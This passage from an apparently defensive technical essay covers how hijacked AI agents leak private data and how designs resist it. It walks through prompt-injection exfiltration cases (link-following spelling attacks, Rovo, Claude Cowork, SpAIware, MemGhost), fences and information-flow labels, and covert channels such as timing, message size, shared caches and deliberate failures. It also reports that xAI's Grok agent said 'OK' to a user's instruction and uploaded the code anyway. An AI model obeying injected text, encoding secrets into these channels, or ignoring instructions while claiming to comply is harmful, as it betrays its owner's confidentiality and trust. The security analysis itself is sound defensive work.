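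This prevents an attacker from writing data into a new address, but the agent can still choose among existing addresses. Embrace The Red describes, and OpenAI acknowledges, a method that uses a separate public page for each letter and digit. A hijacked agent could spell out a secret by loading the page for each character in turn. With 36 pages, each request carries up to log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, and a site with more pages could carry more per request.

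The method is unreliable because requests can arrive out of order and browsers keep copies of pages they have already loaded. If the account number ends in 4417, the browser might request the page for "4" only once. Rehberger suggests that agents should never load the same address twice in a session, which would make repeated characters harder to send. But even a single request can leak information. If the agent shows a certain public image only when the owner's balance is above $10,000, the attacker learns as much as from the blank email in the earlier example.

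The check also leaves the owner to judge unverified links, and an attacker can write text to persuade the owner to open one. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking.

OpenAI offers a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which turns features off instead of judging individual addresses. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode limits images in ChatGPT's replies, restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, and disables agent mode, among other things. This removes many of the features that make an agent useful, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

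Connected apps can still leak data, at least in workspaces where administrators choose which apps to allow. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises administrators to enable app actions that change anything only if they are confident that an attacker can't see the change. The Cowork attack illustrates how hard this is to judge, since a message to oneself looks like a change nobody else can see. OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents all leaks, and mentions enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features among the remaining risks.

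### The display as a sink

In security, a sink is a point where data leaves a system. The owner-only rule treats an email to a stranger as a sink, but the owner's screen can be one too. The rule should therefore let an agent send output to its owner without approval only if no program that handles or displays the output makes an outside request that depends on it.

This covers the owner's phone and laptop, and any chat company server that generates previews. The agent's developer often controls none of these. Buterin's daemon, for example, can verify that a message is addressed to him, but whether the message is safe to open depends on the program he reads it in.

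It is more reliable to have the agent write to its own viewer, which shows plain text and has no network access. D is then empty for every output, so the first assumption holds whatever an attacker writes. The owner gives up web images and clickable links, and has to read the summary outside the usual inbox. A developer who wants to keep using the inbox could remove all formatting and addresses before sending. But this filter would have to catch everything that any of the owner's mail programs might treat as an address.

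A safe display does not stop requests that the agent makes itself. Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's project-tracking and document tools, was vulnerable to both kinds of leak. PromptArmor found in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* that Rovo displayed images from addresses in its replies, but the main attack did not need them. Hidden instructions in an uploaded file made Rovo add text from private documents to a web address and then open it. The user saw only the suggestions they had asked for. Turning off web search for the whole organisation did not prevent this, because Rovo still had its tool for opening web pages. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026, and Rovo was still vulnerable more than two months later.

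## Leaks through searches, fetches and stored memory

Rovo leaked private text by opening a web page. Reading a web page requires sending a request for it, and whoever runs the server sees that request. The proof for an owner-only agent therefore assumes that the attacker cannot see what the agent reads.

Let F(u, s) be all the requests the attacker sees when the agent works with the attacker's text u and the owner's secrets s. Even if the agent sends the attacker no messages and the owner's display requests nothing, confidentiality requires that

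F(u, s) = F(u, s') for every u, s and s'.

A hijacked model that can open web pages can make F almost anything. The equation holds if the agent's requests go only where the attacker can't see them, or if the model making the requests has never had access to the secrets.

### Searches and fetched pages

A search query can disclose private data without any attack. If the owner's doctor emails a diagnosis and the agent looks it up, the search company learns about the illness. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* describes Buterin's set-up, in which the agent searches through SearXNG, a program that queries many search engines, so one search can reach several companies. To search less, he keeps a large folder of downloaded reference material on his own computer. He would also like someone to build a search tool that hides the sender behind an anonymising network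 such as Tor. This would help with ordinary searches, but a hijacked model could still put the owner's name and account number in the query.

Anthropic tried to prevent leaks through fetched pages by restricting which addresses Claude could open. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's fetch tool accepted only exact addresses that the user had typed, that Claude's search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. An injected instruction to add private data to the end of an address therefore failed. But in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to follow links. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, leading to further pages of the same kind. The site told Claude that it had to identify its user by spelling out the name one link at a time, and each request revealed one letter.

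Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. All three were in Claude's memory of earlier chats, so the attack needed no access to email or files. The site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

An agent that can open only search results can still leak information through which result it opens. Dongol analyses this kind of leak in an example called Conditional Fetch, in which an injection makes the agent open one of the attacker's pages if a secret is 0 and another if it is not. Both addresses are harmless in themselves, but the attacker runs the servers and sees which page the agent opened.

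An agent can leak data even if it is allowed to fetch only one address. In Dongol's Allow-List example, that address is a newsletter. An attacker injects an instruction to fetch the newsletter if the secret is 0 and otherwise to try a forbidden address, which the program blocks. Anyone who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns one bit. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so an attacker who could get 27 such yes-or-no answers could identify it.

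Removing the live request altogether is safer. When a user turns on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, the agent reads stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI says that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". An attacker who runs a website then sees no requests, whichever pages the agent opens. However, search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI still sees the requests, but it already sees the rest of the conversation.

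### The model provider as a recipient

Most agents use a model that runs on another company's computers. At every turn, the agent's program sends that company the whole text so far. In the morning summary, the model provider receives the new mail, and the account number if the model has looked it up, before the agent produces any output. The label for such an agent must therefore be {owner, provider}, and the guarantee becomes that nobody except the owner and the provider learns anything.

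Many owners will accept this, but they have to trust the provider to pass nothing on. In January, Willison (2026) reported a case in which a provider's own service relayed data to an attacker. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent (not Microsoft's Copilot Cowork), could by default contact only a short list of domains. One was Anthropic's developer API, which lets customers upload files to their accounts. PromptArmor injected instructions for the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account, and included the key to that account. The agent sent the files only to Anthropic, but the attacker could then download them.

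The provider may also collect more than the prompt. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, researchers at Cereblab found that xAI's Grok coding agent uploaded the entire codebase it was working on to xAI's servers, including old versions that might still contain passwords the programmers had since deleted. When the researchers told it never to upload a file, it replied "OK" and uploaded the code anyway. This leak involved no injection, and an owner-only rule inside xAI's program could not have protected the user from xAI. Privacy settings are separate from protection against injection. OpenAI notes that Lockdown Mode does not change whether it may use a person's conversations to improve its models.

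Buterin avoids the problem by running a model on his own laptop. He finds local models good enough for summaries and translation, but when his could not solve a hard programming problem, he gave it to Claude. When a remote model is needed, he suggests having the local model remove private data from the question first. This protects the data from a curious provider, but a local model that has just read the attacker's email may be hijacked too, and could write the account number into the question. He also suggests running remote models in trusted execution environments, hardware designed to reveal only a program's output and to prove which program it is running. He warns that people regularly break this hardware, so it reduces leaks but does not rule them out.

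### Keeping private messages away from the internet

Buterin's messaging daemon stops an agent from emailing strangers, but the agent's search tool doesn't pass through the daemon. His suggested extension addresses this gap by letting only processes without internet access see private messages. A developer could build it as two agents, one that searches the web but never sees the owner's mail or notes, and another that reads them but has no network access and writes only to the owner.

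In Denning's terms, information may flow from the web agent to the private agent but not back. The web agent can save a page about train times for the private agent to use in the morning summary. If the page contains an injection, it may hijack both agents, but the web agent has no secrets to leak, and the private agent can't send its secrets to an attacker. F then depends only on u, so the equation holds.

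The private agent can't run any web search that depends on private data. If a friend's email suggests a restaurant, the agent can't look up its opening hours, because the name came from a private message. The owner can choose to reveal the name by typing it into the web agent. An offline folder like Buterin's helps in some of these cases, because the private agent can search it freely.

Dongol observes that combining secure agents can produce one that leaks. In his model, an agent that can only read the inbox is secure, and so is one that can only fetch pages, but an agent with both tools leaks. Two separate agents can accidentally become such an agent if they share a memory.

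### Delayed leaks

Many agents save notes so they can remember an owner's preferences or continue a task the next day. The program loads these notes into the model's input at the start of a later session, which would otherwise begin with an empty context. The owner-only rule doesn't restrict saving a note, because saving it to the owner's disk sends it to nobody else.

On Monday, an agent without internet access reads the owner's bank details in their notes and saves the account number to memory as useful information. On Tuesday, the owner asks a different agent, which has web access but can't read the notes, to compare savings accounts. This agent loads the same memory, opens a page with a planted instruction, and sends the number to the attacker in a web address. The number leaks even though the second agent can't read the notes, because the memory stored it without a label marking it as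 private.

Attackers can also plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. In the SpAIware attack, which Rehberger published in 2024, a document or web page made ChatGPT save an instruction that applied to every later conversation. The instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the user's messages, so the leak continued even if the user never reopened the document or page.

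Forkast describes a more recent attack, MemGhost, which starts with a single email. When the agent processes the email, it silently writes the attacker's instructions to a file that it will load in future sessions. In 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools. Once an instruction is in memory, the attacker does not need to get another email past the model. Memory is easy to overlook as a risk, and Lockdown Mode, for instance, does not change how ChatGPT's memory works.

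### Labels that last between requests

If an agent loses a memory's label when saving the memory, one fix is to save the label too. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent that does this. In their example, a user asks on Monday for an invoice from a company called Acme and tells the agent to keep the details. An attacker has altered the invoice to include the attacker's bank account and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay yesterday's invoice.

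The stored instruction may reach the model that plans Tuesday's actions and change the plan, which Girrens and Wang call a delayed planning attack. What they call a delayed execution attack needs no instruction. The plan can be exactly what the user wanted, but the payment goes to the attacker's account because the stored invoice lists that account number.

SPA handles each request in four steps:

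1. A planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It sees the user's request and descriptions of stored results, such as "details of the Acme invoice", but never the results themselves.

2. A checker works through the plan and calculates a label for every value, covering both confidentiality and integrity. Anything retrieved from memory gets back the label it had when the agent saved it.

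3. The checker compares these labels with what each tool may receive. If any tool call breaks the policy, SPA rejects the whole plan. It does not ask the planner to try again, since repeated attempts might eventually get an unsafe plan accepted.

4. An ordinary program carries out the approved plan without changing it, then stores the results with their labels.

When a step requires understanding untrusted text, SPA uses a quarantined model, which reads the text but cannot use tools. Its output inherits the labels of its input, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. In the savings example, the account number would still be labelled private when it was retrieved from memory on Tuesday, and the checker would reject a plan to put it in a web address.

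The checker also labels decisions. If a plan sends a message only when a private value meets some condition, SPA treats the message as private, whatever it contains. Dongol gives the example of an agent called Tagged Branch, which sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0 depending on a quarantined model's answer. An injection can make that answer depend on the owner's notes, so the digit can reveal something about them. A checker that examines only the message's contents would allow it, because both digits are public constants.

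Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks with planted instructions, and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version where each task takes two to five successive requests. They ran SPA with and without the label checks, using a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without an attack.

| Benchmark | Attack success without labels | Attack success with labels | Tasks completed without labels | Tasks completed with labels |
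|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

Two of the remaining successes on AgentDojo-MQ were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan, so the benchmark may have miscounted them. But planning before reading had already defeated almost every attack, so the labels had little left to prevent. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that the planted instructions only weakly test delayed attacks. Showing stored values to the planner, which should make delayed planning attacks possible, raised attack success only from 0.3% to 0.6%. The results are therefore poor evidence that stored labels stop delayed leaks in practice. The better argument for the labels is that the checker applies the same rules to a stored value as to a fresh one.

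In tests with labels on, SPA stopped about 53% of runs on the original benchmark, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. A plan to pay a genuine invoice does this, for example, because the account number has to come from the invoice. An agent meant only to prevent leaks could leave out these integrity checks and would probably complete more tasks, although Girrens and Wang did not test confidentiality checks alone.

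### The fence

An agent can wait to become owner-only until it first reads something an attacker may have written. Before then, nobody can have injected anything, so it can safely use whatever tools the owner's task requires. A fence is a control that withdraws tools from an agent at a set point in its run. If the fence withdraws every tool that can reach other people when the agent first reads untrusted content, the agent is owner-only from then on.

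Dongol studies fences for agents that turn the owner's request into a fixed plan and then carry it out. A program called a monitor allows or refuses each tool call. The model can depart from the plan only by following an instruction in the untrusted text it has read.

His Leaky Summariser, the agent from the discussion of noninterference, obeys an email and fetches a web address containing its user's account number. In Fenced Summariser, the monitor withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model still obeys the instruction and requests the fetch, but the monitor refuses, so the attacker sees nothing. The user loses no functionality because the plan never required a fetch.

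The fence has to close early enough. Dongol compares three agents that have a tool for sending messages and can lock it:

- **Late Fence** reads the attacker's email, then a secret, and then locks the tool. The model can obey the email between reading the secret and locking the tool, so the secret leaks.
- **Middle Fence** reads the email, locks the tool, and only then reads the secret. This protects the new secret, but the model can still send out anything private that was in the agent's memory from the start.
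- **Early Fence** locks the tool before it reads the email. The model never has both the attacker's instructions and a way to send messages, so nothing leaks.

Middle Fence is the mistake a developer is most likely to make, because its order of steps looks safe to someone who considers only the secret the task uses. But an agent that remembers earlier conversations has secrets before it reads anything. A fence for that agent would have to close before the first step of the task, because a malicious tool provider can hide instructions in its tool's description, which the program loads at the start of the session.

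### Relative security

A fenced agent may send private data at its owner's request before the fence closes. That would be a leak under noninterference, but relative security counts only the leakage that an injection adds. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

Let A(u, s) be what the attacker sees from the real agent, and R(u, s) what they see from the reference agent. The secrets s include anything in memory at the start. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets s and s',

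if A(u, s) ≠ A(u, s') for some text u, then R(v, s) ≠ R(v, s') for some text v.

The condition is that if an attacker can use an injection to tell two secrets apart, they could also have done so by sending some text to the reference agent, which can't be injected. Leaky Summariser fails this condition because two account numbers produce two different fetches, while the reference agent never fetches anything, so no text v could distinguish the account numbers.

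The texts u and v may differ, and Dongol's Meeting Reply example depends on this. Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker instead writes "send your calendar", and the agent sends it. This agent fails noninterference even without the injection, but it satisfies relative security because the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting. In the Reset Code example, the agent also has access to a private reset code, and the attacker's injection is an instruction to include the code in the reply. No genuine request would make the reference agent do this, so the agent fails relative security.

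An agent can meet this standard even if an injection makes it reveal much more than it otherwise would. For example, an agent might let strangers guess a four-digit code and reply "yes" or "no". A wrong guess eliminates only one of the 10,000 possible codes, while an injection that makes the agent send the code reveals it at once. The agent is still relatively secure, because an attacker could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them. Dongol gives an example of the same form and defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rules it out by letting v depend on u but not on the secrets.

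If an agent's plan sends nothing to outsiders, the reference agent reveals nothing, so relative security is equivalent to noninterference. An owner who only wants a morning summary therefore gets the same protection from relative security, even though it is the weaker definition in general.

### The fence theorem

Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that a fence makes any plan relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection can call. The theorem holds for any injected text, however likely the model is to obey it, under two conditions.

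The first is that each injection causes a single tool call. An injection that makes the model carry out several steps can leak without calling a tool. In the Poisoned Variable example, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its author. The injection replaces the stored email text with the secret, so the plan sends the secret instead. The fence blocked the fetch tool but not the sending tool, which the plan needed. Running injected steps on a temporary copy of the agent's memory prevents this if the fence also covers reads.

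The second condition is that the model follows injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. It may follow them at any step, but the choice of step can't depend on a secret or on whether the monitor refused an earlier call. A real model has access to both, so an attacker could tell it to act only if the account number starts with a 4.

The theorem does not cover some of the leaks described above, including side channels such as timing. It also does not cover tools whose replies depend on the call, such as a search engine run by the attacker, who could read private data in the query and choose the results accordingly. The theorem's basic attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but the definition compares only runs in which the same number of messages arrives between reads. So a blank email sent only when the owner's balance is above $10,000 would not by itself count as a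 leak.

Agents whose model chooses every tool call are also excluded, because they have no fixed plan and so no reference agent. Most current agents work this way, including the one in the running example. A simpler argument covers them if the fence withdraws every tool that anyone other than the owner can observe. The model reads nothing from the attacker until the fence closes, so its output before then cannot depend on u, and the attacker sees nothing afterward. The attacker's whole view is therefore the same for every u, so an injection adds nothing to it. This holds however long the injection is and however often the model obeys it. The argument still assumes that timing and refusals are invisible and that the agent's memory contained no injection at the start.

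Such a strict restriction blocks useful work. Web pages are untrusted content, so an agent that fetches live pages could open one and then no more. An agent that reads a public bug report could not publish a fix for the bug. Dongol points out that his definition doesn't count these losses, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same abilities. An agent that isn't allowed to do anything is perfectly secure by this measure, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

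### Opening the fence again

An agent that runs for months can't keep its sending tool disabled after reading its first email. In Dongol's Stale Loop, the agent regains this tool whenever its owner provides a new daily report, while yesterday's malicious email is still in the model's context. The model follows the instructions in the old email and sends out the new report. Dongol's Session Loop restores the tools only after starting a new session with an empty context. He proves this is safe as long as the model doesn't keep following injected instructions forever.

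Stored memory can undo the protection. Dongol models SpAIware as an agent that starts a new session for each request but loads its long-term memory, which contains the attacker's instruction. The fence closes when the agent reads a web page but not when it loads the memory, so the session begins with the attacker's instruction loaded and the tools available. Treating the memory as untrusted content fixes this, because loading it then closes the fence.

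With a single memory file, this would make the agent owner-only from the start of every session. SPA's separate labels are more flexible because a developer could let an agent load notes that came only from the owner and still use its tools. The agent would not become owner-only until it retrieved something from an email or a web page.

### Approving a tool or a message

An owner who wants the agent to answer an email after reading it must allow an exception to the output restriction. The owner could approve each reply, but the protection then depends on exactly what the approval permits.

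In Dongol's Tool Approval example, Alice reads a proposed reply and approves it, which permits the agent's next use of the sending tool. An email from the attacker has told the model to send out Alice's private data. If the model does so after she approves the reply but before the plan sends it, the monitor allows the message. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply she approved. A limit on the number of messages has the same weakness, because an injected message can go first if the agent may send one message per run.

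In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text of a message, and the monitor allows only a message identical to it. Dongol proves that an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages then receives only the replies she approved, provided the model does not keep obeying injections forever. Buterin's daemon also asks him to approve each message.

One small leak remains through timing. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the monitor lets the injected message through one step before the plan would have sent the same text. The attacker receives the same words either way, but can tell from when they arrive whether the two texts match.

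## Leaks through timing, message size and failures

Even if the owner approves every word of a reply, the time it arrives can leak a secret. The proof for an owner-only agent excludes such leaks by assuming that the attacker cannot observe timing or failures. This assumption is harder to enforce than a check on a message's recipient, because everything a program does takes time and other people can often measure the effects.

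### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to keep an untrusted program from passing information to anyone except its caller. In his scenario, a customer gives private data to a service that someone else wrote, and the service may try to send the data to its author. An owner-only agent poses the same problem, with the owner as the customer and a hijacked model as the service. Lampson points out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer no evidence.

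Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the service's author can open, but others are less so. If the operating system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it, the service can signal by opening and closing a file that it may only read. Its author can pick up the signal by repeatedly trying to write to that file. The service can also calculate heavily for one second and do very little the next, while one of the author's programs measures how fast the computer is running. The measurements will be noisy, but Lampson notes that a suitable code can get a message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero.

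Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" for a route like this last one, which nobody intended for communication. Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, defines a side channel as a covert channel that an attacker exploits just by watching. A hijacked model can signal through a covert channel on purpose and exaggerate the signal, for example by pausing for ten seconds instead of a few milliseconds. With a side channel, an observer infers secrets from an agent that is working normally. A model that resisted every injection would therefore send no deliberate signals for an attacker, but its side channels would stay open.

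In the earlier design with two agents, one reads private mail without network access and the other searches the web without seeing the mail. The mail can still leak through the load on a shared computer, without the private agent sending anyone a message. Suppose both agents run on the same laptop and an attacker hijacks both. The private agent can signal a 1 by making its model write a long text, which is heavy work for a laptop, and a 0 by staying idle. If the web agent has a tool that runs code, it can recover the digits by timing its own work and then put them in a web address.

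Each channel has its own possible observers:

| Channel | Who can observe it | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Load on a shared computer | Another program on that computer | How fast its own work runs |
| Requests to a permitted service | The service, or anyone who controls the network in between | How many requests there are, and when |
| Streamed model replies | An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi | The size and timing of encrypted data |
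| A cache in a model service | Another customer of that service | How quickly the service answers their own prompts |
| Failed runs | Anyone who receives something only when a run succeeds | Whether it arrives |

Some of these channels matter only if the attacker can see the owner's network traffic, which a stranger who has only sent the owner an email can't do.

### The number and timing of harmless requests

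Suppose an agent may write to its owner and request one fixed web address, which returns the weather forecast for the owner's city. A hijacked model can't add anything to the address, but it can choose how often to request it. If it makes between 0 and 15 requests each morning, the count has 16 possible values and carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. An eight-digit account number is about 27 bits, so leaking it takes seven mornings. The model could instead make a single request and choose which minute of an hour to send it, which carries up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits.

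The weather service can read this signal, and so can anyone who controls the network between the agent and the service. Encryption hides a request's contents but not the fact that the agent sent it.

An attacker who receives an owner-approved message can see when it arrives without access to the network. A hijacked agent could draft a harmless reply to the attacker and encode information in the minute at which Buterin's daemon shows it to the owner. If the owner approves it at once, the arrival time reveals that minute. Most owners would take between a few minutes and several hours, which would add enough noise to make the channel very slow. The daemon could remove most of the remaining leak by sending all approved messages at 6 p.m. each day, so that the agent could influence only the day a message is sent, but this would delay replies by up to a day.

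### The size and rhythm of encrypted replies

A language model produces its reply one token at a time, and most services stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS, the encryption that websites use, hides the text of each piece but not its length:

size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + a constant.

Anyone who can watch the connection therefore gets a sequence of sizes and times. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tested in *Whisper Leak* whether this sequence reveals what a conversation is about. They chose one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no service could answer from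 a cache. Then they trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and times, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

Accuracy here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a classifier that ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others, and about 50% for random guessing. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. In most cases, message sizes alone were enough to pick out these conversations.

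An eavesdropper on real traffic would encounter the topic far less often than in this test. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that, with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering, a classifier could still find 20% of the target conversations on 17 models without any false alarms. The evidence for this estimate is weaker. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000, it would raise about five false alarms for each correct one, and a test with fewer than 12,000 ordinary conversations can't reliably rule out an error rate that low. McDonald and Bar Or also advise interpreting the estimate conservatively. However, accuracy was still rising as they added training data, and they did not test longer conversations, which may reveal more.

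This attack needs no injection, but it reveals only a topic, not an account number. A hijacked model could leak the number over the same connection by choosing words whose lengths encode its digits. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which Weiss and colleagues recovered the lengths of individual tokens from encrypted replies, then used a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences from those lengths.

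They tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the fixes worked unusually badly:

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The reply appears in larger jumps |
| Insert fake pieces at random | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

The fixes helped more on Microsoft's version of DeepSeek R1, where fake pieces reduced the score of classifiers that used sizes alone from 87.8% to 70.8%. Sending tokens in batches removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but it isn't dependable, since the best classifiers still scored about 99% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the current attack impractical, though a better attack could change that.

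The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed fixes, while several others had declined or not replied. The attack scores for the 28 models all predate those fixes. Sending each reply in equal-sized pieces at a constant rate would give stronger protection, but it would slow replies and waste a lot of data.

### Caches shared between customers

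When two prompts begin with the same text, a model provider can reuse cached calculations from the first, so the second reply starts sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can use this difference in speed to learn something about other people's prompts. McDonald and Bar Or summarise an attack by Zheng and colleagues, in which an attacker who shares a server with other customers sends guesses at their prompts and notes which ones get a fast reply. Some services also reuse work for prompts with a similar meaning, which lets an attacker test for a topic without knowing the exact words.

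Suppose an attacker knows everything in the owner's prompt up to the account number, and the cache can match one digit at a time. The attacker tries all ten possibilities for the first digit, keeps the one that gets a fast reply, and moves on to the next. An eight-digit number takes at most 80 guesses, compared with 100 million if the attacker had to guess all the digits at once.

This would be difficult against a personal agent. The attacker would have to know, word for word, the developer's instructions and any mail or notes that come before the number, and reach the same server before it clears the cache. If the cache matches only long blocks of text, the attacker must guess a whole block at once. The attack would work better against standard forms, where everything except one entry is predictable. A provider can prevent it by keeping a separate cache for each customer, but then has to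 repeat calculations for text that many customers share.

### A failed run as a signal

Suppose the owner has approved a fixed automatic reply, "Thank you for your message", which the agent's program sends after it processes each email. The attacker's email tells the model to look up the account number and, if the first digit is below 5, to output something that crashes the program. The attacker then receives the reply only if the first digit is 5 or higher. Each email reveals one bit, so 27 emails with well-chosen questions can identify an eight-digit number. The developer can prevent this by sending the reply before the model reads the email, so that nothing the model does can affect it.

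*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns of the same kind of leak. It recommends that tools return errors as ordinary results instead of interrupting the program, and that the program take the same steps and the same time after an error as after a success.

The work concerns CaMeL, an agent design in which a model writes a program for the owner's task and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels on the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a leak in how CaMeL recovers from errors. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the model for another one, but the loop that does this is outside the interpreter, so no label passes from one attempt to the next. A leak could work as follows:

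1. The first program causes an error if a certain bit of a secret key is 1. If the bit is 0, it carries on and sends a harmless public message.
2. After an error, the loop asks the model for a second program.
3. The interpreter runs the second program as if nothing secret had influenced it, although it exists only because the bit was 1. The second program may therefore send a different public message.
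4. The attacker learns the bit from which message arrives.

CaMeL censors its error messages to limit leaks, but even a censored message reveals that an error occurred. If each run leaks one bit, leaking a 128-bit key takes 128 runs. An attacker would still have to get CaMeL to run suitable programs, and the model that writes them doesn't read untrusted text. The leak therefore suggests a gap in CaMeL's guarantee, but not necessarily an easy attack.

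Randori, an agent built by the LLMbda team, avoids the leak by testing and repairing its program on made-up data, so the errors it uses to make repairs can't depend on the owner's secrets. It then writes a final version and runs it once on the real data. But it can't repair a program that fails only on the real data.

### When a guarantee ignores failure

Many tools that track labels, including LLMbda, guarantee only termination-insensitive noninterference, which ignores whatever an attacker learns from whether a program finishes. People often defend this guarantee by arguing that an attacker can learn at most one bit per run this way.

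Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008) showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that programs that produce output as they run can leak more than one bit by failing to terminate. Their example prints 0, 1, 2 and so on to a public channel and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret number, so the last number it prints is the secret. Three established tools accepted programs of this kind because the secret does not affect the value of any printed number and the endless loop prints nothing.

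They also proved that an attacker who watches a single run can't do fundamentally better than this slow count. At each point, the property allows the program either to print its next output, which must be the same for every secret that gets that far, or to go silent. An attacker who makes at most t observations therefore sees one of at most t + 1 possible results. A secret of N bits has 2ᴺ possible values, so a program that always reveals it needs a running time of at least 2ᴺ − 1. If all the values are equally likely, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most (t + 1)/2ᴺ. In an experiment, their program leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. At that rate, leaking a credit card number would take about 18.5 days, and leaking a 128-bit key would be infeasible.

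This protection disappears if the attacker can run the program repeatedly with new input. *Multi-run security* (Birgisson and Sabelfeld, 2011) describes a program that hangs if a certain bit of the secret is 1. The attacker chooses which bit to test, and so can learn a 128-bit key in 128 runs. One of the same three tools had approved a program that leaked about one bit per second this way, fast enough to reveal a credit card number within a minute.

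An agent that reads mail every day is in this second position because every email is new input from a possible attacker. Birgisson and Sabelfeld propose preventing secret data and attacker-controlled data from jointly affecting whether a program finishes. A language model combines the two in everything it writes, so an agent can follow this rule only if the surrounding program finishes the same way whatever the model outputs.

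LLMbda gives a limit on leaks that is useful for agents that rarely fail. For any two secrets, the difference in what an observer sees is at most the average of the two probabilities, one for each secret, that the run doesn't finish. If that average is 1%, the outputs reveal very little. The limit doesn't help when an attacker can make the agent fail on demand.

### How long a slow leak takes

Engineers describe a channel by its capacity, the highest average number of bits per use that it can carry reliably. For k signals that the receiver never confuses, this is log₂ k, as before, but noise reduces it. For a yes-or-no signal that the receiver misreads with probability p, the capacity is

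C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With p = 0.1, C is about 0.53, so a signal that is wrong one time in ten still delivers the same secret but takes about twice as long as an error-free one.

The time needed to leak a secret is its size in bits divided by the channel's rate in bits per second. The table compares a rate of one bit per second, roughly what Birgisson and Sabelfeld measured, with one bit per day. An agent might leak one bit per day if it runs once each morning and the attacker can see whether it failed.

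| Secret | Size | At one bit per second | At one bit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit account number | 27 bits | 27 seconds | 27 days |
| Random password of eight lowercase letters and digits | 42 bits | 42 seconds | 42 days |
| Encryption key | 128 bits | About 2 minutes | 128 days |
| Mailbox of one gigabyte | 8 billion bits | About 250 years | About 22 million years |

A channel too slow to leak a whole mailbox can still leak a password. It can also leak the important parts of the mailbox, because a hijacked model can read the mail and select them. A 100-character summary is 800 bits in a standard encoding, which takes just over 13 minutes to send at one bit per second, and revealing whether the owner has a particular illness takes only one bit.

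Lampson suggested that customers willing to accept some leakage could limit a covert channel's capacity, which would take fewer resources than closing it. For an agent that holds passwords or medical letters, the limit would have to be extremely low.

### Fixed schedules, retry limits and isolation

Lampson's full solution is masking, in which the caller decides everything the confined program puts into a channel outsiders can observe. For an agent, the surrounding program would follow a fixed schedule. It might start the morning summary at 6:00, request the weather exactly once, and exchange the same number of messages with the model provider every day, at set times and all padded to the same size. At 7:00 it would show the owner either the summary or a failure notice, and the network traffic would look the same in both cases.

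The schedule delays the agent's work and wastes computation, since the agent must use as much computation on a quiet morning as on the busiest one the schedule allows. If more mail arrives than the schedule can handle, the agent has to leave some of it unread, because running late would itself leak information.

Limiting retries adds less overhead but only slows a leak. If an agent may retry up to three times and an observer can count the attempts, there are four possible counts, which can leak up to two bits per run. Without retries, a visible failure still leaks one bit, and the agent fails more of its owner's tasks. A daily limit on runs also slows the leak, but as the table shows, one bit a day can leak an account number within a month.

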